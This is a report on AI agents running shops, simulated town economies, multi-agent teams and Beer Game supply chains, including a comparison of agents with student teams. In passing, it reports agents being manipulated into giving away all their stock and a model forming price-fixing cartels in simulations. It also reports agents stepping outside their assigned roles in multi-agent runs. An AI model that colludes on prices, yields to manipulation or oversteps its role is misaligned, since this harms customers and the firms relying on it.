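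Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested their own vending machine, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

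Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna a credit card and $100,000. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

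Five months later the $100,000 was down to $60,000. Slashdot, summarizing an SFGate reporter's visit, describes an odd mix of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and says revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Customers had to buy through Luna by telephone, and when the reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. New boutiques run by people often lose money too, and the founders had said they did not expect a profit. Without a comparable shop run by people, we can't tell how much of the loss was Luna's fault. But a shop helps match supply to demand mainly by choosing goods that people want, and on this evidence Luna did that badly.

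Andon Labs has tested stronger models in simulated vending businesses. *Andon Labs*, a summary of an Anthropic safety document, describes a competition involving Claude Mythos Preview whose instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page from a news tracker, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 underperformed in a simulation and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. If this brief second-hand account is right, a stronger model does not necessarily run a business better, and it may learn undesirable pricing behavior.

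### A town where prices hardly moved

None of these trials tested whether agents' prices can coordinate a whole economy. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a lakeside tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. Its 100 language-model agents had wallets and bank accounts, and could work shifts, buy food and talk. Some agents also owned a business and could set its prices and pay its wages. The full study has 91 runs, but its main result compares two groups of eight or nine runs that differed in how many tourists arrived. Each of these runs lasted two simulated weeks.

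| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per simulated hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with a sale (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Total revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Total wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue rose to roughly 4.6 times its earlier level because about 50% more businesses made a sale and each took in about three times as much. Wages rose by 3%, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 42% of the time if tourists had no effect on wages. Because revenue grew much more than wages, wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Agents changed the prices of only about 12 of 3,981 menu items.

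Agents succeeded in about 96% of the economic actions they attempted, such as buying a meal or starting a shift, but they tried to set a price only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. To coordinate by price, somebody has to notice a full café and charge more, or offer higher pay for an extra shift, so that customers spread out and workers move to where they are needed. Agents could therefore complete their own transactions correctly and still learn nothing about crowding from prices or wages.

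In a second experiment, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees directly to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. This money also barely circulated, and the agents still held 96.7% of it 13 simulated days later. By two estimates they spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, while human households typically spend 20% to 50%. In a real town, some of that money would reach shops as extra demand, and the shops might restock or change their prices in response.

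The design of the town probably explains part of the result. Only some of the 100 agents owned a business, so unless each owner had many, most of the 762 businesses had no agent who could change their prices. Menus started with fixed prices, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this built-in stickiness from the agents' own reluctance to change prices. Real restaurants do not usually rewrite their menus within two weeks either. The simulation also had no automatic link between sales and wages. A real café with three times as many customers would need more staff, so its wage bill would rise even if the owner never thought about pay.

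The study is a preprint from a company, Karela Technologies, which has released the data but not the simulation. The team planned 30 runs for each condition but completed only nine. It used two fairly small open models, Qwen3.8-27B for most runs and gpt-oss-20b for a comparison. Switching to gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the team measured, including a 23% drop in the median agent's wealth and a more than doubled failure rate for economic actions. Removing the agents' memory, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the economy. Because the results depend so much on the model, they may not hold for larger models.

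Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, a simple test that they did not run. If wages then followed demand, the problem would be mainly in the instructions and easy to fix.

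## Teams of agents working to a plan inside a firm

Agents inside a firm have the same principal and can read the same stock and vehicle records, so a planner can give them orders and they don't need to bargain. It is less clear when a firm gains by splitting a job among several agents instead of giving it to one.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of arranging agents. In the first, a single agent does the whole job in one sequence of steps, however many tools it uses. In the second, several agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the third, a central orchestrator divides the job among workers, checks their results and can send work out again. In the fourth, agents message one another as peers over several rounds until they agree. The fifth has an orchestrator but also lets some workers message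 each other directly.

### One breakdown, two arrangements

When a lorry carrying chilled salad to six shops breaks down, the haulier has to find out how long the load will stay cold, which other lorries have room, which drivers can legally keep driving and which shops will accept a late delivery.

A process with a central orchestrator might resemble the one in *AutoMARS* (Quan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for comparing the risks of possible logistics sites. A manager agent plans the work and picks specialists, such as one for natural disasters and one for transport. The specialists work in parallel, and a "reflection" agent returns the combined result to the manager if it finds gaps.

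The haulier's orchestrator would ask one agent about lorries, another about drivers and a third about the shops. Lorry A is nearby and has room for everything, so the orchestrator gives it all six deliveries. A checking agent notices that the route takes 130 minutes and that A's driver has only 90 left. The orchestrator then leaves four deliveries with A and gives the other two to lorry B. But B has a broken tail lift, so it can't unload at one of its two shops, which has no loading dock. The lorry agent had a record of the broken lift, but the orchestrator had asked only about space and location.

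If each lorry has its own agent and they work as peers, the broken-down lorry's agent announces six deliveries and the others make offers. B's agent can mention the tail lift without being asked, because it reads B's own records. But A and B may both offer to take the same four shops, and they would need more messages to settle who takes them. No agent is responsible for checking the whole plan, so the group could miss that the detour will make A late for its original customers. Communication also becomes harder as the fleet grows, because *n* peers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five lorries form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, whereas an orchestrator with twenty workers has only twenty links to manage.

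A single agent might take longer, because it would have to look everything up itself. But it would have the details of the tail lift, the driver's hours and the missing dock when it chose the route.

### Why long jobs need checking

Suppose the replanning takes 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors, which the agent then fixes. One error in five still gets through, so each step goes wrong 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time, and the chance of a faultless job is

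0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Both calculations assume that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, that one uncaught error ruins the job, and that the checker never rejects good work.

The checker's errors are probably not independent of those of the agent it checks. If both read the same out-of-date driver records, the checker will tend to approve the agent's mistakes. A checker that caught 20% of errors would raise the success rate from 36% to only 44%. Shared causes can also make the simple calculation underestimate the success rate. If all the errors came from one bad record that spoiled all 20 steps together on 5% of days, the job would succeed on the other 95%.

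Very long jobs need far more reliable steps than these. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, an agent can average only about 0.7 errors per million steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task with no errors by splitting it into single steps. That is a strong argument for splitting a job when each step makes sense by itself. Choosing a lorry is harder to split this way because the choice depends on the driver, the route and the docks.

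### What a controlled comparison found

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. Otherwise, a team might do better only because it used more computation.

| Task | Success of a single agent | Best team | Worst team |
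|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixture) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixture) | −70.0% (independent) |

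The changes are percentages of the single agent's score, so the 9.2% gain for peers on web navigation is a rise in the success rate from 31.8% to 34.7%. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. The planning tasks, which involved making objects in the game Minecraft, do not divide well. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages. Replanning deliveries can be only partly divided, because agents can gather facts about lorries and drivers in parallel,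 but each choice in the new route limits the next.

The study's best-known figures are for what it calls error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. This is an estimate, based on the logs of each run, of how much extra work arises from failures of coordination between agents, with a single agent set at 1. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues also compared the rates of failed tasks, and teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

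| | Single | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification in the logs | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Average share of tasks failed | 53.4% | 63.0% | 53.7% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| Average turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |

Independent agents had the highest failure rate, which fits the idea that checking helps. But the amplification figure did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues adjusted for other features of the teams. An orchestrator's checks seem to prevent a lot of wasted work and a much smaller number of failed jobs.

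Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time and to hurt above that level. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two programming sets, though the office tasks are a partial exception. The statistical evidence for the exact threshold is weaker, because the regression term behind it failed the strictest checks. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes another limit, that in every test the agent received a task and then acted alone. At a haulage firm, by contrast, drivers and customers would keep phoning in with new information.

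### How teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 traces, or logs of runs, from seven software frameworks for building teams. The failure rate ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They identified 14 types of failure and put them in three groups:

- System design: an agent disobeys its task or steps outside its role, as when the agent that looks up drivers' hours starts assigning drivers.
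- Misalignment between agents: a worker drifts off the task or ignores what another agent has told it, such as a warning about a tail lift.
- Verification: nobody checks the result properly, so a 130-minute route goes to a driver with 90 minutes left.

The three groups of failures often occur together. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) reports design failures in 58.1% of the traces, misalignment in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%. About three quarters of the traces had at least one failure, and those traces had failures from an average of 2.2 of the three groups. Cemri and colleagues report gains of 9.4% and 15.6% from redesigning teams, but many failures remained, and they concluded that better models alone would not be enough.

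*MASIF* (2026), a later paper, used a language model to search 1,828 traces for "implicit failures", which are faults in the process that the final answer may hide. Of these traces, 1,048 came from the collection by Cemri and colleagues. The model found 383 failures in 165 runs of Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator, an average of more than two per run. But when two people rechecked 45 traces from the whole set, they found 21 failures that the model had missed.

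*EAIR* (2026) gives a much lower count. Its auditing agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, examined 100 of the older traces for risks in how the agents interacted. It reported problems in 29, including at least one from every framework. The two counts are hard to compare because the audit looked for a narrower kind of problem than Cemri and colleagues did and had to cite evidence from the log for each one. A firm that relied on such an auditor would need to know how many faults it misses, which can't be learned from a clean report.

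The arrangement also affects which failures are likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from forecasting tests. In one, peer criticism made a team abandon a minority view that was correct. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence from the earlier ones into a confident forecast. Each is a single case, but similar failures are easy to imagine at the haulier. Three agents might talk a fourth out of a correct warning about a closed road, or a guess about the repair time might become a firm promise to a shop after two handovers.

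### What splitting a job costs

A language model produces each output from its context, the text it is given as input. A single agent can keep the whole history of a job in its context. In a team, each agent has only part of the history and gets the rest from other agents' summaries, which leave things out.

He's model estimates how much gets lost. It assumes that an agent with *b* findings in its context carries each one forward with probability 0.57 × *b*^−0.34, so findings crowd one another out as the pile grows. A single agent with 100 findings would then keep

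100 × 0.57 × 100^−0.34 ≈ 12

Splitting the findings among ten subagents, so that each handles only ten, doesn't reduce the loss from crowding. Each finding must now get through both a subagent's summary and the orchestrator's, and 10^−0.34 × 10^−0.34 = 100^−0.34. Apart from crowding, the extra summary loses 43% of what reaches it. He also estimates, from the traces of Cemri and colleagues, that one in sixteen briefs between agents goes off target. These two losses leave the team with about 54% of what the single agent keeps, or roughly 6 findings.

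The real loss may be smaller. He derived the 0.57 from web research by single agents and counted a search result as lost if the agent did not use it in its next turn, even if the result was useless. The estimate for misdirected briefs treats all the work that follows as wasted, though some of it would probably be usable.

Splitting work among subagents does protect the orchestrator from errors. If a subagent reads a wrong address and later discards it, the address disappears with the subagent's context. Suppose each item an agent takes in has a 2% chance of being wrong. An agent that takes in 100 items has a 13% chance of avoiding every error, while an orchestrator that takes in ten summaries has an 82% chance. He acknowledges that this exaggerates the benefit, because one wrong fact rarely ruins a job.

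Teams also use more tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write and that AI companies charge for. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning on average. A single agent spread them over 7.2 turns, or about 670 per turn, while a team with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns and had about 170 per turn. Larger teams would have even fewer per turn, since the study's fitted curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents.

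However, a team may be cheaper for a big enough job. A single agent rereads its context as it works, so its cost rises faster than the number of findings. By He's estimate, a team delivers more for the same money once a job involves about 403 findings. Few jobs are that big at present. In 7,244 recorded sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, a typical session received 22 to 40 tool results, and only 7.8% of sessions used a subagent. Agents mostly delegated near the start and were no more likely to delegate as their contexts filled up. Dealing with one broken-down lorry probably falls well below the threshold, but replanning a national fleet after a snowstorm could exceed it.

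### Stronger agents and larger jobs

As single agents improve, firms might need fewer teams, or they might give teams larger jobs. The newest tests mostly favour a single agent for work it can already do.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 build software projects from written descriptions. It scored 94.4 alone and 90.5 with subagents, which cost 1.4 times as much. When the subagents ran mostly on a cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, it scored 88.0. The study used ten tasks with one run each, and in four of its team runs the session ended while subagents were still working, so the difference in scores might be partly chance or a fault in the set-up. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), a team and a single agent, both using GPT-6.1 Sol, designed power systems for eight regions. Their plans cost the same in five regions, and the team's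 plan cost slightly more in the other three. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) found that one agent working in a loop was cheaper overall than a team.

*PACE* (2026), which pools older and newer comparisons, supports this. Teams beat a single agent in 37% of 358 comparisons when the agent answered once, and in 24% of 360 when it could make several attempts. Teams can win when a token limit cuts a single agent's reasoning short. In an experiment by Tran and Kiela that *PACE* summarises, teams led by 7.7 percentage points when reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but the single agent led at limits of 500 tokens or more.

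A team can also make up for a model's failure to look things up. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from company data. GPT-5.5 often answered without checking the data, and adding an orchestrator raised its accuracy by 37 to 47 percentage points on the tests where this was common. Forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to take some action first, or to make as many tool calls as the team, closed at most 37% of the gap. The single agent would look once and then repeat its original answer. The orchestrator worked better because it asked for evidence that specialists had to supply. Gemini, which started at a similar accuracy but already looked things up, gained less than one point. The orchestrator also made careful agents more confident and less thorough, so a firm could lose accuracy by keeping a team once its model looks things up without one.

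Teams may still be better for larger jobs. Whether an agent is above the 45% threshold depends on how hard the job is for it, so a firm that gives a better model harder work may fall below the threshold again. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* explains that the mathematical case for single agents assumes an agent's accuracy stays the same however full its context is. If accuracy falls as the context fills, splitting the job among agents works better once the job is long enough. Better models will probably increase that length, but a firm run entirely by agents would also have much longer jobs than those in any of these tests.

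Larger teams would also need good orchestrators, and a model that does a job well may not be good at dividing it up. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, GPT-5.4 came first on six of eight tasks. Among the open models, Kimi-k2.5 was the steadiest at delegating work and Qwen3.5-397b did better at combining results, but DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-5.1 had no consistent advantage. Kim and colleagues found that, on web navigation, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. A firm with a limited budget might therefore do well to spend it on stronger workers.

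Some reasons for using a team have little to do with how capable a single agent is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams are easiest to justify when the agents have different permissions, models, sensors or owners. The haulier may not want the agent that emails shops to have access to drivers' medical records, so it would need at least two agents. And if the lorries, salad and shops belong to three different companies, a single agent could see all the records only if all three agreed to share them.

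## Supply chains in which agents place the orders

Firms that keep their records private can still coordinate if each one orders what it needs from its suppliers. A supermarket orders salad from a packer, and the packer orders lettuce from growers. But each order carries very little information. If a supermarket doubles its order, the packer cannot tell from the number whether customers are eating more salad or it is refilling an empty cold store.

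Orders tend to swing more widely the further back they go in a supply chain, a pattern managers call the bullwhip effect. According to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*, the name came from executives at Procter & Gamble. Shoppers bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to distributors varied, and the distributors' orders to the company varied even more. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how these swings leave firms with too much stock in some weeks and lost sales in others.

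### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, reproduces the effect with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain (the factory decides how many to brew). In a common version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 0.50 a week, and each case it owes but cannot deliver costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

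Suppose every player follows a rule like the one for lettuce crates and orders enough to bring its supply up to a target. With a fixed target, each player would order what it had just sold, and orders would swing no more than sales. But a fixed target would be too low once demand doubled, so suppose each player sets its target at twice its average weekly sales over the last four weeks. When weekly sales jump from four cases to eight, the retailer's average rises from four to five and its target from eight to ten. It orders eight cases to replace what it sold and two more to reach the new target. The wholesaler sees orders jump from four to ten, treats this as demand, and orders 13.

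| Cases per week | Before the rise | Weeks 1–4 after it | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 17.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 24.25 | −2.75 | 10.75 |

The table leaves out the delay before each order reaches the next player, which would only shift the lower rows later. When customers want four more cases a week, the factory brews about 20 more. It then has so much beer that the rule gives a negative number. Chen and colleagues allow negative numbers in their mathematics by assuming that firms can return surplus stock for free, and their simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference.

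### How much each stage adds

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *p* be the number of weeks in the sales average. Let *L* be the number of weeks of sales that the target has to cover, which Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, sets at the delivery time plus one. Each order replaces the latest sales and adds any change in the target:

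order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales *p* weeks earlier

If sales in different weeks are independent, squaring the two multipliers and adding them gives the growth in variance:

variance of orders / variance of sales = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 4, as in the example, the ratio is at least 2.5. Players who also hold safety stock, and adjust it as their forecasting errors change, add more variation. Each player treats the previous player's orders as demand, so the ratios multiply. After four stages, the variance is at least 2.5⁴ (about 39) times that of customer demand. The actual figure in this example, without safety stock, is about 83, because an unusually large order tends to be followed by an unusually small one four weeks later, which makes the next player's orders vary more.

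If the retailer shares its sales figures, all four players can base their targets on the same average. The weeks that each target covers then add up to 8, and the formula gives

1 + (2 × 8)/4 + (2 × 8²)/4² = 13

Orders with 13 times the variance of demand still swing about 3.6 times as widely. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, a journal paper on the same model, concludes that sharing demand data reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. Averaging over more weeks also helps. With *p* = 8, the minimum variance ratio after four stages falls from 39 to about 7 even without shared data, but players take twice as long to adjust fully to a lasting change in demand.

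Besides forecasting, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed three other causes of the bullwhip effect: large batch orders, price changes, and rationing, which leads buyers who expect a shortage to order more than they need. All of these can make orders swing even if every firm behaves sensibly. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, studied how people's mistakes add to the problem in a simple chain with random demand. Their later work found that the effect persists after experimenters remove the usual business causes, partly because participants pay too little attention to stock already on its way, a mistake a learned agent could easily make too.

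### Language models as the players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. Each week an agent received its own stock, unfilled orders, latest incoming order and last delivery, and replied with how much to order. The researchers compared the agents with teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. In some versions an orchestrator told every agent what customers had bought that week, or a budget capped what each agent could spend.

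| Average cost of a 20-week game | No help | Shared customer demand | Budget limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The student teams' costs averaged 3,207, so the best set-up cost 80% less. But a few bad teams pulled that average up. The median team's cost was 1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's without help. The best set-up's cost was still 62% below the median, but only 6% below the best student team's. Long and colleagues had already left out a twelfth team, whose cost of more than 200,000 would have made the students' average far higher.

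The choice of model mattered most. Size alone does not seem to make a model good at placing beer orders, since Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the Qwen model, ran up costs of 11,743. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Long and colleagues credit reasoning ability for the better results, but they are inconsistent about which model did best. They name Qwen-3 4B in the main text but list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without special training in reasoning, in the detailed results.

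The wording of the goal also affected costs. When the researchers changed it from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on newer models negligible, but their detailed results show that the Qwen model's costs rose by 70%.

Other experiments confirm that agents produce a bullwhip effect of their own. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical language models amplified orders up the chain even when demand was transparent, although their orders varied much less than people's. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave agents different attitudes to risk. Agents that prioritized avoiding shortages amplified orders most, and agents that balanced the cost of stock against the cost of shortages amplified them least. A supermarket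 that tells its agent never to run out of milk may therefore cause larger swings in the dairy's orders.

### Same demand, different orders

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, keeping demand and instructions the same. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in its worst run. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 4,026 and 8,912, and for Qwen-3 4B they were 1,585 and 2,847. Student teams' costs varied even more, from 1,583 to 14,755 across six 25-week games, again excluding one extreme team. But each student team had different people, whereas each model played all 30 of its own games.

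Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern agent bullwhip. It occurs when orders for the same week vary between runs of the game, and this variation grows from one player to the next up the chain or from one week to the next for the same player. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation between weeks within a single game. The researchers tested for agent bullwhip with Qwen-3 4B by holding customer demand at four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, slightly for the retailer and much more upstream and in later weeks.

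A small error is enough to start this. Suppose the retailer's agent sets its target one case too high this week and gets it right next week. It orders one case too many and then one too few, and the wholesaler takes both for changes in demand. In a simplified model, Long and colleagues show that if each agent's target is off by a random amount with variance *σ*², then with demand fixed

variance of orders at stage *k* ≥ 2*σ*² (1 + *Γ* + *Γ*² + … + *Γ*^(*k*−1))

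The factor of 2 comes from the pair of wrong orders. *Γ* is the growth at each stage and depends on the forecasting rule. If targets cover two weeks of sales and forecasts put 40% of their weight on the latest order, *Γ* is 3.4, and the variance at the factory is at least 110*σ*². If each agent's target were then typically off by one case, the retailer's orders would vary by about 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 10.5. Very smooth forecasts would bring *Γ* close to 1 and almost remove the ordinary bullwhip effect, but the agents' errors would still add up, making the factory's orders vary by about 2.8 cases. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which may not hold for four copies of one model.

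Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation between runs by asking an agent the same question many times and using the most common answer. The variation remained large even when they raised the number of answers for each order from 10 to 100. They attributed this to a poor ordering policy, since the agents overreact to unfilled orders and neglect beer that is on its way. That cannot be the whole explanation. The most common answer must also have changed from run to run, because an agent that applied a bad rule consistently would place the same orders every time.

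A near tie could cause this. If an agent is equally likely to order 8 cases or 16, then even with 100 answers, 8 will win in about half the runs and 16 in the rest. The runs then continue from different stock levels and drift further apart. The median has the same weakness, and Long and colleagues found that it gave similar results. The mean would be close to 12 every time, but they do not report testing it, and a steady order of 12 could still be wrong.

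### What the remedies achieve

Two other remedies worked much better for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game. One was a budget limit and the other was further training.

| | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training with one shared model | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

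The budget limit is a guardrail, a fixed limit on what an agent may do, enforced outside the agent. It capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing an enormous order. It takes little effort to add, and it works with models that a firm can't retrain. But the researchers knew total demand in advance. A salad packer would have to estimate it, and a limit based on an ordinary summer could block the extra orders that a heatwave requires.

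Sharing data had more mixed effects. Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model in the 20-week games, by 7% to 38%. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but newer models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Data on stock or on beer already ordered helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Such data usually helps people, so a firm cannot assume that a dashboard built for its planners will suit its agents.

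The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on groups of simulated games with random demand. For each player and week, they added up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with the same player's total in the other games of the group. They then adjusted the model's parameters to make orders that led to lower costs more likely. A single model learned from all four roles, so the factory's experience also changed how the retailer ordered. Four copies of the model then played separately, each seeing only its own stock and orders. No order exceeded 100 cases in the test games, even without a budget limit.

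Long and colleagues got their best results, the ones they report, by training one model for all four roles and scoring each order by the player's own later costs. They present this as learning from the costs of the whole chain, which they also tried but which worked less well. When they instead trained a separate model for each role, also on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that local goals do not produce coordination, but both versions used each player's own costs, so the gain may have come from pooling the four roles' experience in one model. Each separate model also had only a quarter as many examples and had to adapt to partners that were changing at the same time.

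### Information that firms may not share

The remedies differ in how much firms have to reveal. A firm can set a budget limit using its own forecast, but to share demand, a supermarket must show its suppliers what it sells. A packer that knows a supermarket is nearly out of salad can hold out for a higher price, and it may also supply rival supermarkets. The supermarket would take these risks while much of the saving went to firms further up the chain, where the swings are largest, so suppliers might have to pay for the data with lower prices.

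Companies also have to share their data honestly. A manufacturer that wants its supplier to build plenty of capacity has a reason to exaggerate its forecast, so standard theory predicts that the supplier will ignore it. In an experiment by Özer and colleagues, however, people's forecasts carried information and suppliers gave them some weight. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated this experiment and eight others with language models. The models reproduced most of the effects, but often not the spread of people's answers. That spread matters because a supplier deciding how far to trust a forecast needs to know how often it will be wildly wrong, as well as whether it is honest on average.

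Pooled training could require cost and stock records from every firm in the chain, which rivals would be unlikely to share. Simulation might avoid this problem. Long and colleagues trained their model on simulated demand, and a software company could do the same and sell the trained model to every firm. The company would still need realistic delivery times and costs, and every buyer would depend on the same model, with the same weaknesses.

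### From four players to a real network

The Beer Game is a good test of ordering under delay, but it leaves out much of what makes real supply chains hard. It has one product, each player has one supplier, and prices never change. Unsold stock does not spoil, as lettuce would. The retailer can also deliver late, whereas a real customer who finds no lettuce buys something else or goes to another shop. The game has no annual contracts, which might steady agents' orders by fixing quantities, and no firms that need several inputs at once.

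The results may also overstate the agents' ability. The game is more than half a century old, and the prompt identifies it as the Beer Distribution Game, so a model could have learned from its training text that demand is about to double. The trained model learned from random demand, but the researchers tested it on the same familiar pattern.

A larger network would not necessarily be steadier. Chen and colleagues show that when many retailers use the same forecasting rule and order from one manufacturer, the minimum growth in variance is the same as with one retailer. Random errors by different shops' agents would partly cancel in the total, as they did for the cafés, but only if the errors were independent. A second supplier can make up for a shortage at the first, but it can also lead an agent to order the same goods twice.

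Some newer tests add a little of this complexity. *AIM-Bench* (2025) includes a network in which small warehouses can order either from a central warehouse or directly from the manufacturer. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) instead simplifies the problem by placing one language model in a Beer Game whose other players follow fixed equations. This setup can show how well a model orders, but not how the errors of several agents compound.

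All these results come from simulations, mostly with small or older models. A cautious firm would probably begin a field trial by having an agent recommend orders while its planners kept placing the real ones. Running the agent several times on each day's figures would show how much its recommendations vary. But agent bullwhip builds up when one agent's orders change the stock and orders that others see, so it would appear only once several firms let their agents place real orders.

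## Economic arguments for and against automating a whole sector

Even if agents could buy, plan and place orders reliably, automating an industry might not be worth the cost. Economists disagree about the value of cheaper coordination, and about whether agents could ever get the knowledge they need. Nobody has automated a whole industry with agents, so the arguments rest mostly on theory, history and rough estimates.

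### Cheaper dealings between firms

In his 1937 account of why firms exist, Ronald Coase argued that transaction costs largely determine what firms do themselves and what they buy. A supermarket, for example, may do better to pack its own salad if dealing with a packer is too much trouble. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to agents, which may come to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. That would shift the boundary between firms and markets.

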